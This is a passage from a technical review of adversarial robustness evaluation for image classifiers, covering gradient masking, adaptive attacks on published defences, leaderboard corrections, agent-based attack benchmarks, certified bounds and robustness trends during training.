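- An attack with an unlimited budget leaves some images correctly labelled. With no limit, the attacker could swap in a picture of something else, so accuracy should reach zero.
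- Random sampling, say of 100,000 points around an image, finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack succeed more often.

The list is incomplete, so a defence can pass all five checks and still mask its gradients. Some cases are much cruder than any on the list. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini demonstrated an attack on a CIFAR-10 defence that had appeared at a top computer security conference that year. The classifier's clean accuracy was 92%. When he ran the defence's own attack code, which follows the gradient towards higher loss, accuracy rose to 100% on the images he used. He then changed one character to make the code move towards lower loss, and accuracy fell to 5%.

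### Nine defences, then thirteen

Athalye and colleagues applied their methods to the nine defences at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, whose papers claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. Under each defence's own threat model, the new attacks cut accuracy to 0% for four of the seven and to 5% and 9% for two more. They only partly circumvented the seventh, an MNIST defence, which kept 55% accuracy. These figures are for the defences without the adversarial training that some of the papers added.

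The remaining two defences both used adversarial training, and neither masked its gradients. The better known, by Madry and colleagues, had an accuracy of 47% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, and the attacks did not contradict its published claims. The defence has held up since. The public leaderboard RobustBench lists a network from the same paper at 44.04% under AutoAttack, which came out two years later.

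Once researchers knew about masking, they changed how they tested defences. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Even so, when they picked thirteen recent defences from the main machine learning conferences, chosen to cover different ideas, they circumvented every one. Under their attacks, most were no more robust than an undefended or otherwise ordinary baseline. In every case but one, where nobody answered the first message, the researchers who built the defence acknowledged that the attack worked.

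These attacks used no new techniques. The original tests had failed because researchers often reused an attack that had beaten some earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had the attack maximise a loss that was a poor proxy for a wrong label, so even a perfect search for the highest loss could have returned an image that the classifier still labelled correctly. The successful attacks were simpler than the ones they replaced. Against several defences that try to detect and reject adversarial images, Tramèr and colleagues chose an ordinary image from another class and altered the input until its values at an inner layer matched that image's. To a detector that reads those values, the altered input looks like a normal member of the wrong class.

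They also examined defences that combined adversarial training with other components, and many were less robust than adversarial training alone. Adversarial training needs an attack that reliably finds adversarial examples. A component that masks gradients weakens that attack, so the network trains on examples that are too easy.

### The multi-scale defence

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024), a more recent case with better evidence than most, reported robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) under AutoAttack at 8/255, without adversarial training. Light adversarial training raised the figures to about 78% and 51%, which would have been records at the time.

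The defence has two main parts. The first copies each image at four resolutions (32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across), adds random noise, shifts and colour changes to every copy, and gives the whole stack to the network at once. The idea comes from the human eye, which constantly makes tiny movements and so never receives quite the same image twice. The second part combines predictions from different layers of the network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had found that when an attack makes the network label a dog as a car, the middle layers still represent mostly a dog, so they train a small classifier on each of several layers and combine the results with a rule named CrossMax.

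A small example shows what the rule does. Suppose three layers give the scores (cat 5, dog 2), (cat 4, dog 3) and (cat 0, dog 12), where an attack has badly fooled the third. Averaging gives cat 3 and dog 5.7, so a single fooled layer decides the label. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's top score, leaving (0, −3), (0, −1) and (−12, 0). It then subtracts each class's highest value across the layers, which is already zero here, and takes the middle value for each class. That gives cat 0 and dog −1, and the label stays correct. (For layers of one network, the rule takes the k-th highest value instead of the median.)

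The defence was persuasive because of how its gradients looked. An attack that started from a blank image and aimed for a class such as "cat" produced cat-like features instead of noise. Fort and Lakshminarayanan hypothesised that a classifier whose adversarial images look meaningful to people will also be robust. Adversarial images for adversarially trained classifiers do look meaningful, and if an attack can produce a recognisable cat, the gradients it follows seem to be useful.

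In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its official code and attacked it. They first plotted the loss around an image and found many spikes, most of which disappeared when they held the random choices constant. They also tested the original attack by retraining the network's last layer so that every image would certainly have an adversarial example nearby. The attack found one only 60% of the time. They then built a stronger attack in stages.

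| Attack (ℓ∞, ε = 8/255) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| plus: compute the change against a version that averages the layers | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| plus: average the gradient over random draws (EOT) | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| plus: more steps, more draws and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result from this attack and an adapted Auto-PGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

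The biggest single drop on CIFAR-10 came from removing CrossMax. This rule makes each class's score depend on one layer at a time, and the choice of layer keeps changing during the attack. An attacker who replaces the rule with a plain average gets a steady gradient, and the resulting images also fool the real defence.

These scores come from only 100 test images, so each has a standard error of several points, but a 51-point fall on CIFAR-10 is far too large to be chance. A more serious limitation is that Zhang and colleagues could not attack the larger and adversarially trained networks behind the 72% and 78% claims, because nobody had released them. The adversarially trained networks may well keep some robustness.

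The first version of the re-evaluation also contained an error. Its attack ran in several stages and measured the budget at each stage from the previous stage's output, so the changes added up and some images ended up ten times further from the original than the rules allowed. After Fort found the error, Zhang and colleagues fixed it, added independent results from a second team, and still found most of the robustness gone. They now recommend saving the finished adversarial images to disk and checking them with a separate program that is independent of the attack. They had seen similarly readable gradients in ME-Net, one of the thirteen defences from 2020, which was also only slightly robust.

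### Corrected leaderboard entries

RobustBench lists two figures for each classifier: its robust accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest robust accuracy that any known attack has reached. In the 2 April 2026 copy of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard for ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255, the two figures differ for 16 of the 99 entries. Eleven of the 16 come from three papers on adversarial training, and for those entries the extra attack lowered the score by at most 0.13 points. For conventional adversarially trained networks, other known attacks seem to lower robust accuracy only slightly below the AutoAttack figure.

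The large corrections all belong to defences that add an unusual component.

| Defence | AutoAttack | Best known attack | Classifier it was built on |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | 18.50% | 7.40% | none |
| Neural ODE block | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |
| MeanSparse, on the top-ranked classifier | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse, on another classifier | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |

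The k-winners-take-all network keeps only the k largest values in each layer and sets the others to zero. With k = 2, a layer with values 5, 3 and 2.9 passes on the 5 and the 3. If the 2.9 rises to 3.1, the 3 is set to zero instead and the output jumps. The network's designers wanted these jumps because they leave an attacker no useful gradient to follow. Auto-PGD and 30 restarts of the gradient-free Square Attack produced the corrected score. Tramèr and colleagues had attacked a different, adversarially trained network with the same component, and RobustBench quotes their result as 0.16%.

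The neural ODE defence adds a block that computes its output by solving a differential equation to an adversarially trained network. The better attack computed adversarial examples against the underlying network, without the block. The full defence mislabelled enough of these examples to lower its score by seven points.

MeanSparse suppresses small variations in a network's internal values around their averages. This flattens the function there and leaves an attack with little gradient to follow, but BPDA restores the gradient. The 2.18-point correction, from 75.28% to 73.10%, puts MeanSparse second on the leaderboard, behind the classifier it modifies, instead of first.

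In all three cases where a comparison is possible, the added component appeared to make the base classifier more robust under AutoAttack, but the modified classifier scored below the base under a better attack. Tramèr and colleagues had described this pattern in 2020. The comparison isn't quite even, because researchers have designed attacks specifically for the modified classifiers, while the base classifiers' scores come mainly from standard attacks.

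RobustBench also flags entries for which AutoAttack may be unreliable. It flags the k-winners-take-all and neural ODE entries but neither MeanSparse entry, so the absence of a flag isn't much reassurance for a defence with a new kind of component.

### Can AI agents do the checking?

Adaptive attacks take an expert's time, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate them because each needs tuning to its target. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents, language models that can write and run code on their own, can carry out these attacks. The agent gets a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must produce adversarial versions of the images within a fixed budget. It breaks the defence if it pushes robust accuracy below half the clean accuracy.

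A combination of the best agents broke 87% of the defences that experts had rewritten as clean teaching exercises, but only 37% of those in their original research code. The best single agent named in the results, built on Anthropic's model Opus 4, broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the original implementations. An earlier version of the work, by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), covered 24 exercises and 51 original implementations, and its best agent broke 21% of the original implementations. The best single agent's rate on original code rose by nine points between March and July 2025, and current agents would probably do better still.

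Many of the failures in the March tests came before any attack had started. The best agent got only 31 of the 51 original defences into a form it could run on an image, and only 22 into a form with a gradient. It mounted a working PGD attack on 11. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of the software library TensorFlow. When a defence's gradient pointed in a useless direction, the agent never found the fix, a skill that detecting gradient masking requires.

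A published score that an agent fails to break has therefore passed only a weak test. A successful attack is stronger evidence, but Carlini and colleagues caution that it doesn't prove that the defence method fails, because they sometimes had to use simplified versions or settings that may not have been the best. They also identified 211 papers with distinct defences and public code, but could get the code running for only 46 after a few hours' work on each. To check the scores of most of the others, an outsider would first have to rebuild the defence.

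### Bounds from a proof

Establishing that a classifier is robust requires ruling out every attack, because a single successful one disproves the claim. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a proof has ruled out every attack. It can never exceed true robust accuracy and is usually lower, because a proof can fail even for an image that no attack can break.

The simplest kind of proof is to compute how a range of values changes as it passes through the network. An example small enough to check by hand is a network with one input pixel, x = 0.5, and two hidden units, a = max(0, 2x) and b = max(0, x). The right class's score exceeds its rival's by a − b − 0.3, which is 0.2 at x = 0.5. For positive x, this difference equals x − 0.3, so the label changes at x = 0.3 and the true margin is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2.

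If the attacker has a budget of 0.05, the pixel lies between 0.45 and 0.55, so a lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and b between 0.45 and 0.55. The lead is then at least 0.9 − 0.55 − 0.3 = 0.05, which is positive, so no attack within the budget can change the label. With a budget of 0.1, the bound is 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.3 = −0.1 and the proof fails, although no attack within that budget can change the label either. The interval bounds combine the lowest a with the highest b, which cannot occur together because both units take the same pixel as input. In general, the guaranteed lead is 0.2 − 3ε, so the method certifies a distance of only about 0.067, a third of the true margin.

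Interval bounds take little more computation than running the network twice. But they get looser with each layer, and are usually too loose to prove anything about a deep network that wasn't trained with such bounds in mind.

Convex relaxation keeps track of how the units depend on each other. The obstacle is the bend in max(0, z), which makes an exact search very slow on a large network. If z can range from l (negative) to u (positive), the relaxation lets the unit's output h take any value in a triangle around the true function:

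$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

With l = −1 and u = 3, the relaxed unit can output anything from 1 to 1.5 for an input of z = 1, while the real unit outputs exactly 1. All the conditions are now linear, so a standard solver can find the smallest lead of the right class that they allow. A positive lead proves the label secure, because the triangle contains every output the real unit can produce. In the one-pixel example, both units stay on the straight part of the function for any budget under 0.2, so the relaxation is exact and certifies the whole margin. In real networks, many units have input ranges that include the bend, and each one loosens the bound. The solver also takes far longer than interval arithmetic.

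### Randomised smoothing

Another kind of proof leaves the inside of the network alone and changes how it is used. Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to an image many times, classifies each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets that label. Then no change with an ℓ2 length below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the outcome, where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard normal and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and R is about 0.64.

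The formula comes from asking how quickly an attacker could drain that 90%. Shifting the image by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. Among all classifiers that give the right label to 90% of the original cloud, the worst for the defender is one with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. Even for that one, the share of copies still labelled correctly is

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

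A shift of 0.3 leaves at least 75% of copies with the right label, and a shift of 0.64 leaves 50%, at which point another label could win. The argument doesn't use the network's weights, so it works for a network of any size.

Nobody can compute p exactly, so the tester estimates it from a sample and uses a cautious lower limit. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, p is at least about 0.87 with 99.9% confidence, and R drops from 0.64 to about 0.56. The guarantee is therefore statistical, with a small, known chance of error. The sample size also limits the radius the tester can certify. Even if all 1,000 copies get the same label, the lower limit for p is 0.993, which gives a radius of about 1.23 when σ = 0.5. Certifying a radius of 1.9 would take 100,000 copies of a single image. More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it also hides the object, which lowers p.

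The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, which combines predictions on many noisy copies of an image, and not to the network run once on the clean image. Its radius is also measured in ℓ2. An ℓ∞ change of 8/255 to a CIFAR-10 image can have an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, so a radius of 0.64 guarantees the label only up to an ℓ∞ budget of about 2.9/255.

### CLEVER, an estimate of a bound

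Some scores resemble proofs but aren't, such as CLEVER, which Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues proposed in 2018. It starts from the sound argument that if the right class leads by g(x), and the lead can't shrink faster than K per unit of distance anywhere near the image, then the margin is at least g(x)/K. For the one-pixel network, the lead is 0.2 and K is 1, which gives the correct margin of 0.2.

K, the steepest slope anywhere in the neighbourhood, is hard to compute. CLEVER estimates it by computing the slope at many random points, keeping the largest value from each batch, and extrapolating to the overall maximum with extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, every sample can miss a small steep region. The estimate of K is then too low, which makes the margin too high, and the result is no longer a lower bound.

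Ian Goodfellow objected in the same year that gradient masking makes this happen systematically. His counterexample was a classifier that first passes its input through a staircase function, much like the defence that rounds pixels to the nearest tenth. The slope is zero at practically every sampled point, so K seems to be zero and the margin infinite. Yet moving a pixel from 0.43 by little more than 0.02 can change its rounded value. Weng and colleagues replied by combining CLEVER with BPDA, which samples slopes as if the staircase weren't there. That answers the counterexample, but because the tester must first recognise the masking, as in an adaptive attack, and the score is still an estimate, a high CLEVER score deserves about as much trust as a failed attack.

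### How close attack and proof can come

Running an attack and a proof method on the same classifier sorts its test images into those with a known adversarial example, those proven to have none, and those still undecided. True robust accuracy lies between the share proven robust and the share still classified correctly under attack.

One RobustBench entry, a five-layer network from 2020 trained to be easy to verify, has both a proven score and an attack score. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, 32.24% of the test images are proven robust and 32.64% survive AutoAttack. On the full test set of 10,000 images, about 40 survive the attack but have no proof. A stronger attack could therefore lower the network's score by at most 0.4 points. Attack results alone cannot establish such a limit for the other 98 entries.

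The certified network labels only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, against 93.68% for the classifier at the top of the leaderboard. That classifier has a robust accuracy of 73.71% under attack, but the leaderboard gives no certified figure for it. Years of attacks on similar networks suggest that its true robust accuracy is close to 73.71%, but a user who needs a guarantee would have to accept a classifier that gets more than half of ordinary images wrong or look for a certificate at a smaller perturbation budget.

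## Robustness measured epoch by epoch in ordinary training

The scores discussed so far describe finished classifiers, but a developer who wants to use robustness to measure training progress needs to know how a single network's score changes from epoch to epoch. Studies of standard training, which uses only unaltered images, conflict even on whether robustness rises or falls. In some, images end up closer to the decision boundary as training goes on, and in others they end up further away. One group reports networks that became almost as accurate under attack as on clean images without ever training on an adversarial example.

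### Margins that shrink as accuracy rises

Mickisch and colleagues ran DeepFool, an attack that looks for the shortest distance from an image to a misclassification, at every epoch of training. Each time, they attacked 1,000 random training images and 1,000 random test images and averaged the distances in both ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Their main example is a convolutional network trained for 40 epochs on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes, and they repeated the measurement with a fully connected network on MNIST. They say that CIFAR-10 gave the same pattern but leave those results to a future version, so the published curves cover only two fairly easy datasets.

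Before training, the images lie very close to a decision boundary. The mean margin jumps during the first epoch to its highest value of the whole run, then falls, steeply at first and more slowly later. Training and test errors also fall while the margin shrinks. Test images are no closer to the boundary than training images. On MNIST, the network soon makes almost no errors, but the margin still falls slightly.

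Overfitting doesn't explain the decline, because the margin fell while the test error was still improving. The network was also large enough to combine accuracy with wide margins, since the same architecture achieved both under adversarial training, with PGD images making up half of each batch. After the initial jump, the mean margin in that experiment fell only a little on Fashion-MNIST and rose on MNIST, where it ended nearly twice as high in ℓ2 as with standard training.

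Mickisch and colleagues offer no proven explanation for the fall. DeepFool's linear formula, which estimates the margin as the top-scoring class's lead divided by the slope of that lead, suggests a possible cause. The cross-entropy loss rewards a large lead but does not directly penalize a steep slope. Suppose an image has a lead of 2 and a slope of 4 after the first epoch, and a lead of 10 and a slope of 25 after the fortieth. With two classes, the network's confidence rises from 88% to 99.995%, but the margin shrinks from 0.5 to 0.4.

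Misclassified images complicate the average margin. They lie much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, and they get closer as training goes on, probably because training pushes the boundary towards them. Suppose an image starts 0.4 from the boundary on the wrong side, and the boundary moves past it until the image lies 0.1 away on the right side. Its recorded margin falls from 0.4 to 0.1, although the classifier now labels it correctly. A score that gives misclassified images a margin of zero would rise from 0 to 0.1. Some of the reported fall may therefore come from how the team counts mistakes, but not all of it can, because the margins of correctly classified images also shifted towards zero. Mickisch and colleagues judge that newly corrected images don't account for that whole shift.

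### Wider margins after the training error reaches zero

Many networks eventually label every training image correctly, but developers often keep training them because the loss can still fall as the network's predictions become more confident. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied this late phase in VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks on seven datasets, from MNIST to ImageNet. They trained for 350 epochs, or 300 on ImageNet, and defined the phase as starting at the epoch when training accuracy reached 99.9% (99.6% on ImageNet).

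They found a pattern they call neural collapse. A network's final layer computes class scores from a list of numbers, called features, that the earlier layers produce for each image. Late in training, the features of all the training images in a class converge on a single point, the class mean. The class means become equally spaced around their common centre, and the network ends up assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean. With ten classes, the angle between any two class means, measured from the centre, approaches 96 degrees, the largest angle that can separate every pair of ten directions.

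They measured robustness with DeepFool's original score, which is relative to the length of the image, on 100 test images per network. Most of the rise in the score came after the training error had reached zero. From that point to the last epoch, the median gain across the networks was 0.0252 and the mean gain was 0.2452. Test accuracy changed much less. Its median gain was 0.35 percentage points, and it fell in three of the 21 networks.

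The median gain of 0.0252 is modest. Papyan and colleagues standardised their images by subtracting each pixel's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If the standard deviation of a CIFAR-10 pixel is about 0.25 on the usual scale from 0 to 1, the gain amounts to an ℓ2 distance of about 0.35, which is a fifth of the ℓ2 length of a change of 8/255 to every value.

The mean gain is almost ten times the median, so a few networks must have gained far more than the rest. Since the median is 0.0252, eleven of the 21 networks gained no more than that, and the other ten must have gained at least 0.48 on average. For comparison, the entire score of the MNIST network in the original DeepFool paper was 0.20. The two scales are not quite comparable, because standardising changes the lengths of the images. Gains this large could also mean that DeepFool sometimes overshot the nearest boundary.

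Papyan and colleagues had expected robustness to improve, because when the class means are equally spaced, the last layer amplifies noise no more in one direction than in another. But an attacker changes pixels, and the earlier layers determine how far those changes move the features. The training schedule may also have caused the improvement. Papyan and colleagues cut the size of the weight updates tenfold at two points in each run, which could have affected both the features and the margins. Their measurements show that neural collapse and the gain in robustness happened together, but not that neural collapse makes a network robust.

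### Delayed robustness

Some networks fit their training set early, do badly on new data for a long time, and then improve sharply, a pattern called grokking. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) asked whether accuracy on adversarial images is similarly delayed in ordinary runs, where test accuracy rises promptly. They attacked test images with PGD throughout training, at six ℓ∞ budgets from 0.03 to 0.20.

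Their main example is a ResNet18, a network with 18 layers, trained on CIFAR-10 without adversarial examples. Its accuracy under attack began to rise after about 10,000 steps (updates of the weights), and after 200,000 steps it almost equaled the accuracy on unaltered test images. At the batch sizes they tried for this kind of network, from 64 to 512 images, 200,000 steps is about 260 to 2,050 epochs. Mickisch and colleagues trained for far fewer epochs, only 40.

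They call the effect delayed robustness and report it for several other image classifiers, including convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a ResNet18 on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. It also appeared in a fully connected network trained on only 1,000 MNIST digits, which took five steps per epoch, so its robustness began to rise after about 2,000 epochs. Robustness appeared earlier in deeper or wider networks, with larger batches and with more training images, and later when the network had to memorise more images with random labels.

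#### Local complexity and region migration

Humayun and colleagues explain delayed robustness by the shape of the function that a network computes. In many networks this function consists of flat pieces, or linear regions, joined at creases. Each crease lies where the input z of some unit max(0, z) is zero. Local complexity counts the creases close to an image:

1. Choose 25 random directions at right angles to one another. Step a small distance r from the image both ways along each, usually 0.005, to get 50 surrounding points.
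2. Pass all 50 points into the first layer and compute z for every unit at every point.
3. Count the units for which z is positive at some points and negative at others. The crease of such a unit must pass between the points.
4. Pass the points on to the next layer, repeat, and add up the counts.

For a one-pixel image with x = 0.5 and r = 0.05, the surrounding points are 0.45 and 0.55. Suppose a layer has three units, max(0, x − 0.48), max(0, x − 0.3) and max(0, 0.52 − x). The first and third bend between 0.45 and 0.55, so the local complexity is 2. If training moves the first bend from 0.48 to 0.40, the local complexity falls to 1. Computing it requires no labels or attack. The measure is approximate because each layer distorts the neighbourhood it receives, but the distortion is small when r is small.

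Averaged over many images, local complexity typically fell after the start of training, rose until the network had fitted its training set, and then fell again. During the final fall, which Humayun and colleagues call region migration, the creases move away from the training and test images and gather near the decision boundary. The researchers checked this with SplineCam, a program that computes the creases exactly on a flat slice through the space of images. In one MNIST network, two slices near the boundary contained 88,362 and 123,156 linear regions, while two equally large slices farther away contained about 32,000 and 33,000.

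In their experiments, the final fall in local complexity always began before robustness started to rise. They don't know why the creases move so late in training.

Low local complexity is not enough for robustness, however. Logistic regression is linear everywhere and so has no creases, yet Goodfellow and colleagues raised its error rate to 99% with small perturbations. Robustness depends on the slope inside a linear region as well as the region's size, and local complexity doesn't measure slope. A fall in local complexity may be a useful sign that a network has entered a new phase of training, but it is a poor measure of how large a perturbation the network can withstand.

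#### Batch normalisation

The ResNet18 differed from most networks of its kind because it had no batch normalisation. This common component rescales the input z of each unit using the average μ and standard deviation s of z over the current batch of images:

$$z' = \gamma\,\frac{z - \mu}{s} + \beta,$$

where the network learns γ and β. When Humayun and colleagues added it to the CIFAR-10 convolutional network and left everything else unchanged, the late rise in robustness disappeared. In their summary of the experiments, they report that with batch normalisation the rise either did not occur or came much later, for both this network and the ResNet18.

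Suppose a unit receives z = 6, 7 and 8 for three images, all far from its bend at zero. Batch normalisation subtracts the average of 7, giving −1, 0 and 1 before rescaling, so the bend now passes through the middle of the data. The learned β can move it again, but normalisation keeps moving bends towards the images, against the direction of region migration. In a ResNet18 with batch normalisation trained on the full ImageNet dataset, local complexity kept rising.

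### Repeating the measurement with AutoAttack

Almost all of these curves come from PGD, an attack that can fail even when the network is not robust. Humayun and colleagues include one plot in which accuracy under AutoAttack also rises, in a run where test accuracy improved late in training. Two later papers used AutoAttack more widely and reported opposite results for ordinary training.

The three researchers who had reported delayed robustness wrote *GrokAlign* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) with a fourth. They trained a convolutional network on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images for 36,000 steps, or 9,000 epochs, and attacked it at 4/255. With only weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, accuracy under attack fell during training. Accuracy under attack improved when they added a penalty on the size of the network's slopes to the loss. This penalty acts on the denominator of the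 margin formula, which the cross-entropy loss does not limit.

Walker and colleagues also prove which slopes are best in a simplified case. Suppose that, near an image x, every class score is a multiple of the same weighted sum u·x, with no constant added. The label can change only when u·x reaches zero, and the distance to that point is

$$d = \frac{|u \cdot x|}{\|u\|_2} = \|x\|_2\,|\cos\theta|,$$

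where θ is the angle between u and the image. The margin is largest when u points along the image itself. If the cosine is only 0.02, the margin is 2% of the image's length. The penalty increased this alignment in the CIFAR-10 network, while with weight decay alone the alignment stayed low. A real network usually crosses a crease before it reaches the ideal distance, so the formula explains why alignment helps but doesn't predict a deep network's margin.

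Their declining curve is hard to reconcile with the word "always" in the title of the 2024 paper. Robustness might have emerged with more training, since Humayun and colleagues found that a small training set delays it and that weight decay sometimes does too. But no experiment could disprove the claim if every run without the effect is dismissed as too short.

Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), from Cambridge and Oxford, ran an independent test in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*. They trained a ResNet18 without batch normalisation and a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, and a larger vision transformer on Imagenette. (A vision transformer splits an image into patches and shares information between them.) In all three models, accuracy under AutoAttack rose late in training as local complexity fell. Layer normalisation, which the transformers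 use to rescale values within a single image instead of across a batch, did not prevent the effect.

Their version of AutoAttack was lighter than the standard one, with 10 steps instead of 100 for each gradient attack and 2,000 queries instead of 5,000 for Square Attack. They also allowed only tiny perturbations, with ε = 0.0025 on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is less than one grey level in an 8-bit image and about a twelfth of the usual 8/255. On MNIST they used ε = 0.03, while Goodfellow and colleagues had used 0.25.

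#### Removing the largest activations

Fahradyan and colleagues attribute region migration to massive activations, a few internal values that grow thousands of times larger than the rest. The distance from a layer's input h to a unit's crease, where the unit switches on or off, is |w·h + b|/‖w‖. With w = (1, 1) and b = 0, an input of (0.3, −0.2) is only 0.07 from the crease. If the first value grows to 100, the distance becomes about 71, and a small change in the image can no longer switch the unit. They prove that large enough activations keep every crease at least a chosen distance away, provided that each unit gives the large value enough weight.

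To test the connection, they set the four largest activations in the small vision transformer to zero and measured consistency, the share of predictions that an attack leaves unchanged, whether or not the predictions are right. Consistency fell from 39.84% to 21.88%, and local complexity rose from about 48 to 62. Zeroing four random activations instead left consistency at 38.75%. The percentages for the intact network and for the one without its largest activations are all multiples of 1/128, which suggests a test of 128 images. If so, the number of unchanged predictions fell from 51 to 28, which is probably too large a drop to be chance.

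The random control is weak, though. Removing the largest values also cut clean accuracy from 71.88% to 59.38%, while removing random ones barely changed it. A damaged network's answers may be easier to change for reasons unrelated to region migration. A fairer control would reduce clean accuracy by the same amount through damage elsewhere in the network.

Even the intact network was fragile. If this test used the same ε as the curves, a perturbation of less than one grey level changed six in ten of its predictions.

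### Reconciling the results

| Study | Network and data | Length of training | Attack | Score in ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mickisch and colleagues | convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST; fully connected network on MNIST | 40 epochs | DeepFool, absolute distance | falls after the first epoch |
| Papyan and colleagues | three architectures on seven datasets, with batch normalisation | 300–350 epochs | DeepFool, relative distance | rises after training error reaches zero |
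| Humayun and colleagues | ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, without batch normalisation | 200,000 steps | PGD, ε from 0.03 | rises after about 10,000 steps |
| Walker and colleagues | convolutional network on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images | 36,000 steps | AutoAttack, ε = 4/255 | falls |
| Fahradyan and colleagues | ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, without batch normalisation; vision transformers | long past the levelling of test accuracy | light AutoAttack, ε = 0.0025 | rises late |

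Differences in the phase of training explain part of the conflict. Mickisch and colleagues describe their Fashion-MNIST network's error rates after 40 epochs as good but not yet competitive, so their run probably ended before the late phase began. The early fall and the later rise could then be parts of one curve. In the example above, a lead of 10 and a slope of 25 gave a margin of 0.4. If further training raised the lead to 20 but the slope only to 40, the margin would recover to 0.5. The MNIST run fits this account less well, because the margin kept falling slightly after the errors had almost vanished. Walker and colleagues' network fits it even less well, because its robustness declined over 9,000 epochs.

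The difference between absolute and relative distance matters less than it seems. An image's length stays the same throughout training, so dividing by it can't turn a falling margin into a rising one for any single image. Dividing changes only each image's weight in the average. Misclassified images don't explain the conflict either, since both DeepFool studies measured the distance to a change in the predicted label, whether or not the original prediction was right. The counting effect is probably small in the late phase, when few test images switch between wrong and right.

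Scores rose in Papyan and colleagues' networks, which used batch normalisation, while Humayun and colleagues found that batch normalisation removed the rise. Both findings can be true because the two groups measured different quantities. If all of a network's margins grow from 0.002 to 0.004, its mean distance doubles, while its robust accuracy at ε = 0.03 stays at zero. Networks with batch normalisation may therefore gain robustness late in training on a scale too small for the PGD test to detect.

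The meaning of ε also depends on how the software scales pixel values, which Humayun and colleagues do not state. If the values run from 0 to 1, their smallest budget of 0.03 is close to 8/255. If they standardised the images using a typical standard deviation of 0.25, the same budget allows a change of only about 2/255 on the 0-to-1 scale.

#### Overconfident networks and weak attacks

Long training can also make PGD fail. On every image dataset except MNIST, Humayun and colleagues ran PGD for ten steps of 0.0156 each. No pixel could move more than 0.156 from its starting value, so the attack could not use the full budgets of 0.16 and 0.20.

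A more serious concern is the gradient masking that Croce and Hein had traced to overconfidence. With two classes and ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, PGD loses its gradient once the correct class's logit exceeds the other by more than about 17. Training without weight decay long after the network has fitted its data tends to keep increasing this lead. Accuracy under PGD would then climb towards clean accuracy late in training even if the margins in input space had not changed. Humayun and colleagues report a curve of this shape.

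This can't explain every late rise. Fahradyan and colleagues still saw robustness increase under AutoAttack, which includes a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. Measuring local complexity doesn't require an attack. So delayed robustness seems real at very small budgets in some networks. The claim that a ResNet18 ends up almost as accurate under attack as on clean images is much less certain. One could test it by running the full AutoAttack at 8/255 on the network saved after 200,000 steps.

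DeepFool may have a related problem. Mickisch and colleagues define their version using class probabilities, which flatten out as the network becomes confident. The flatter slope makes the boundary seem further away, so the attack takes steps that are too long and overestimates the margin. This error would grow during training, so the true margins would have fallen more than the measured ones did. If Papyan and colleagues also attacked probabilities, the same error could have produced some of their largest gains.

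RobustBench lists a standardly trained CIFAR-10 network with a robust accuracy of 0.0% under AutoAttack at 8/255, which shows that standard training can produce an accurate classifier with no measurable robustness at the usual budget. The score doesn't refute delayed robustness, because the network probably uses batch normalisation and a training run of normal length. If a longer run without batch normalisation could bring robust accuracy at 8/255 close to clean accuracy, ordinary training might rival the best adversarially trained classifiers. That result would be so surprising that it would need testing with more than a ten-step PGD attack.

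### Watching the score during a training run

A developer can't read a robustness score as a progress bar. In the runs of Mickisch and colleagues, the mean margin peaked after the first epoch, so choosing the version of the network with the largest margin would mean choosing one that had barely started to learn. An early fall in the margin is compatible with healthy training and is no reason to stop. (Adversarial training has its own late fall in robust accuracy on test images, called robust overfitting.)

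Accuracy under PGD is more informative once test accuracy has levelled off, because it can show that the network is still changing. If it rises late in a run, the developer should repeat the attack with the logits divided by a constant, or with a loss that ignores their scale. If the rise disappears, the network has become more confident, not more robust. If it remains, plotting accuracy at several perturbation budgets will show whether the gain extends to perturbations large enough to matter or only to those smaller than one grey level.

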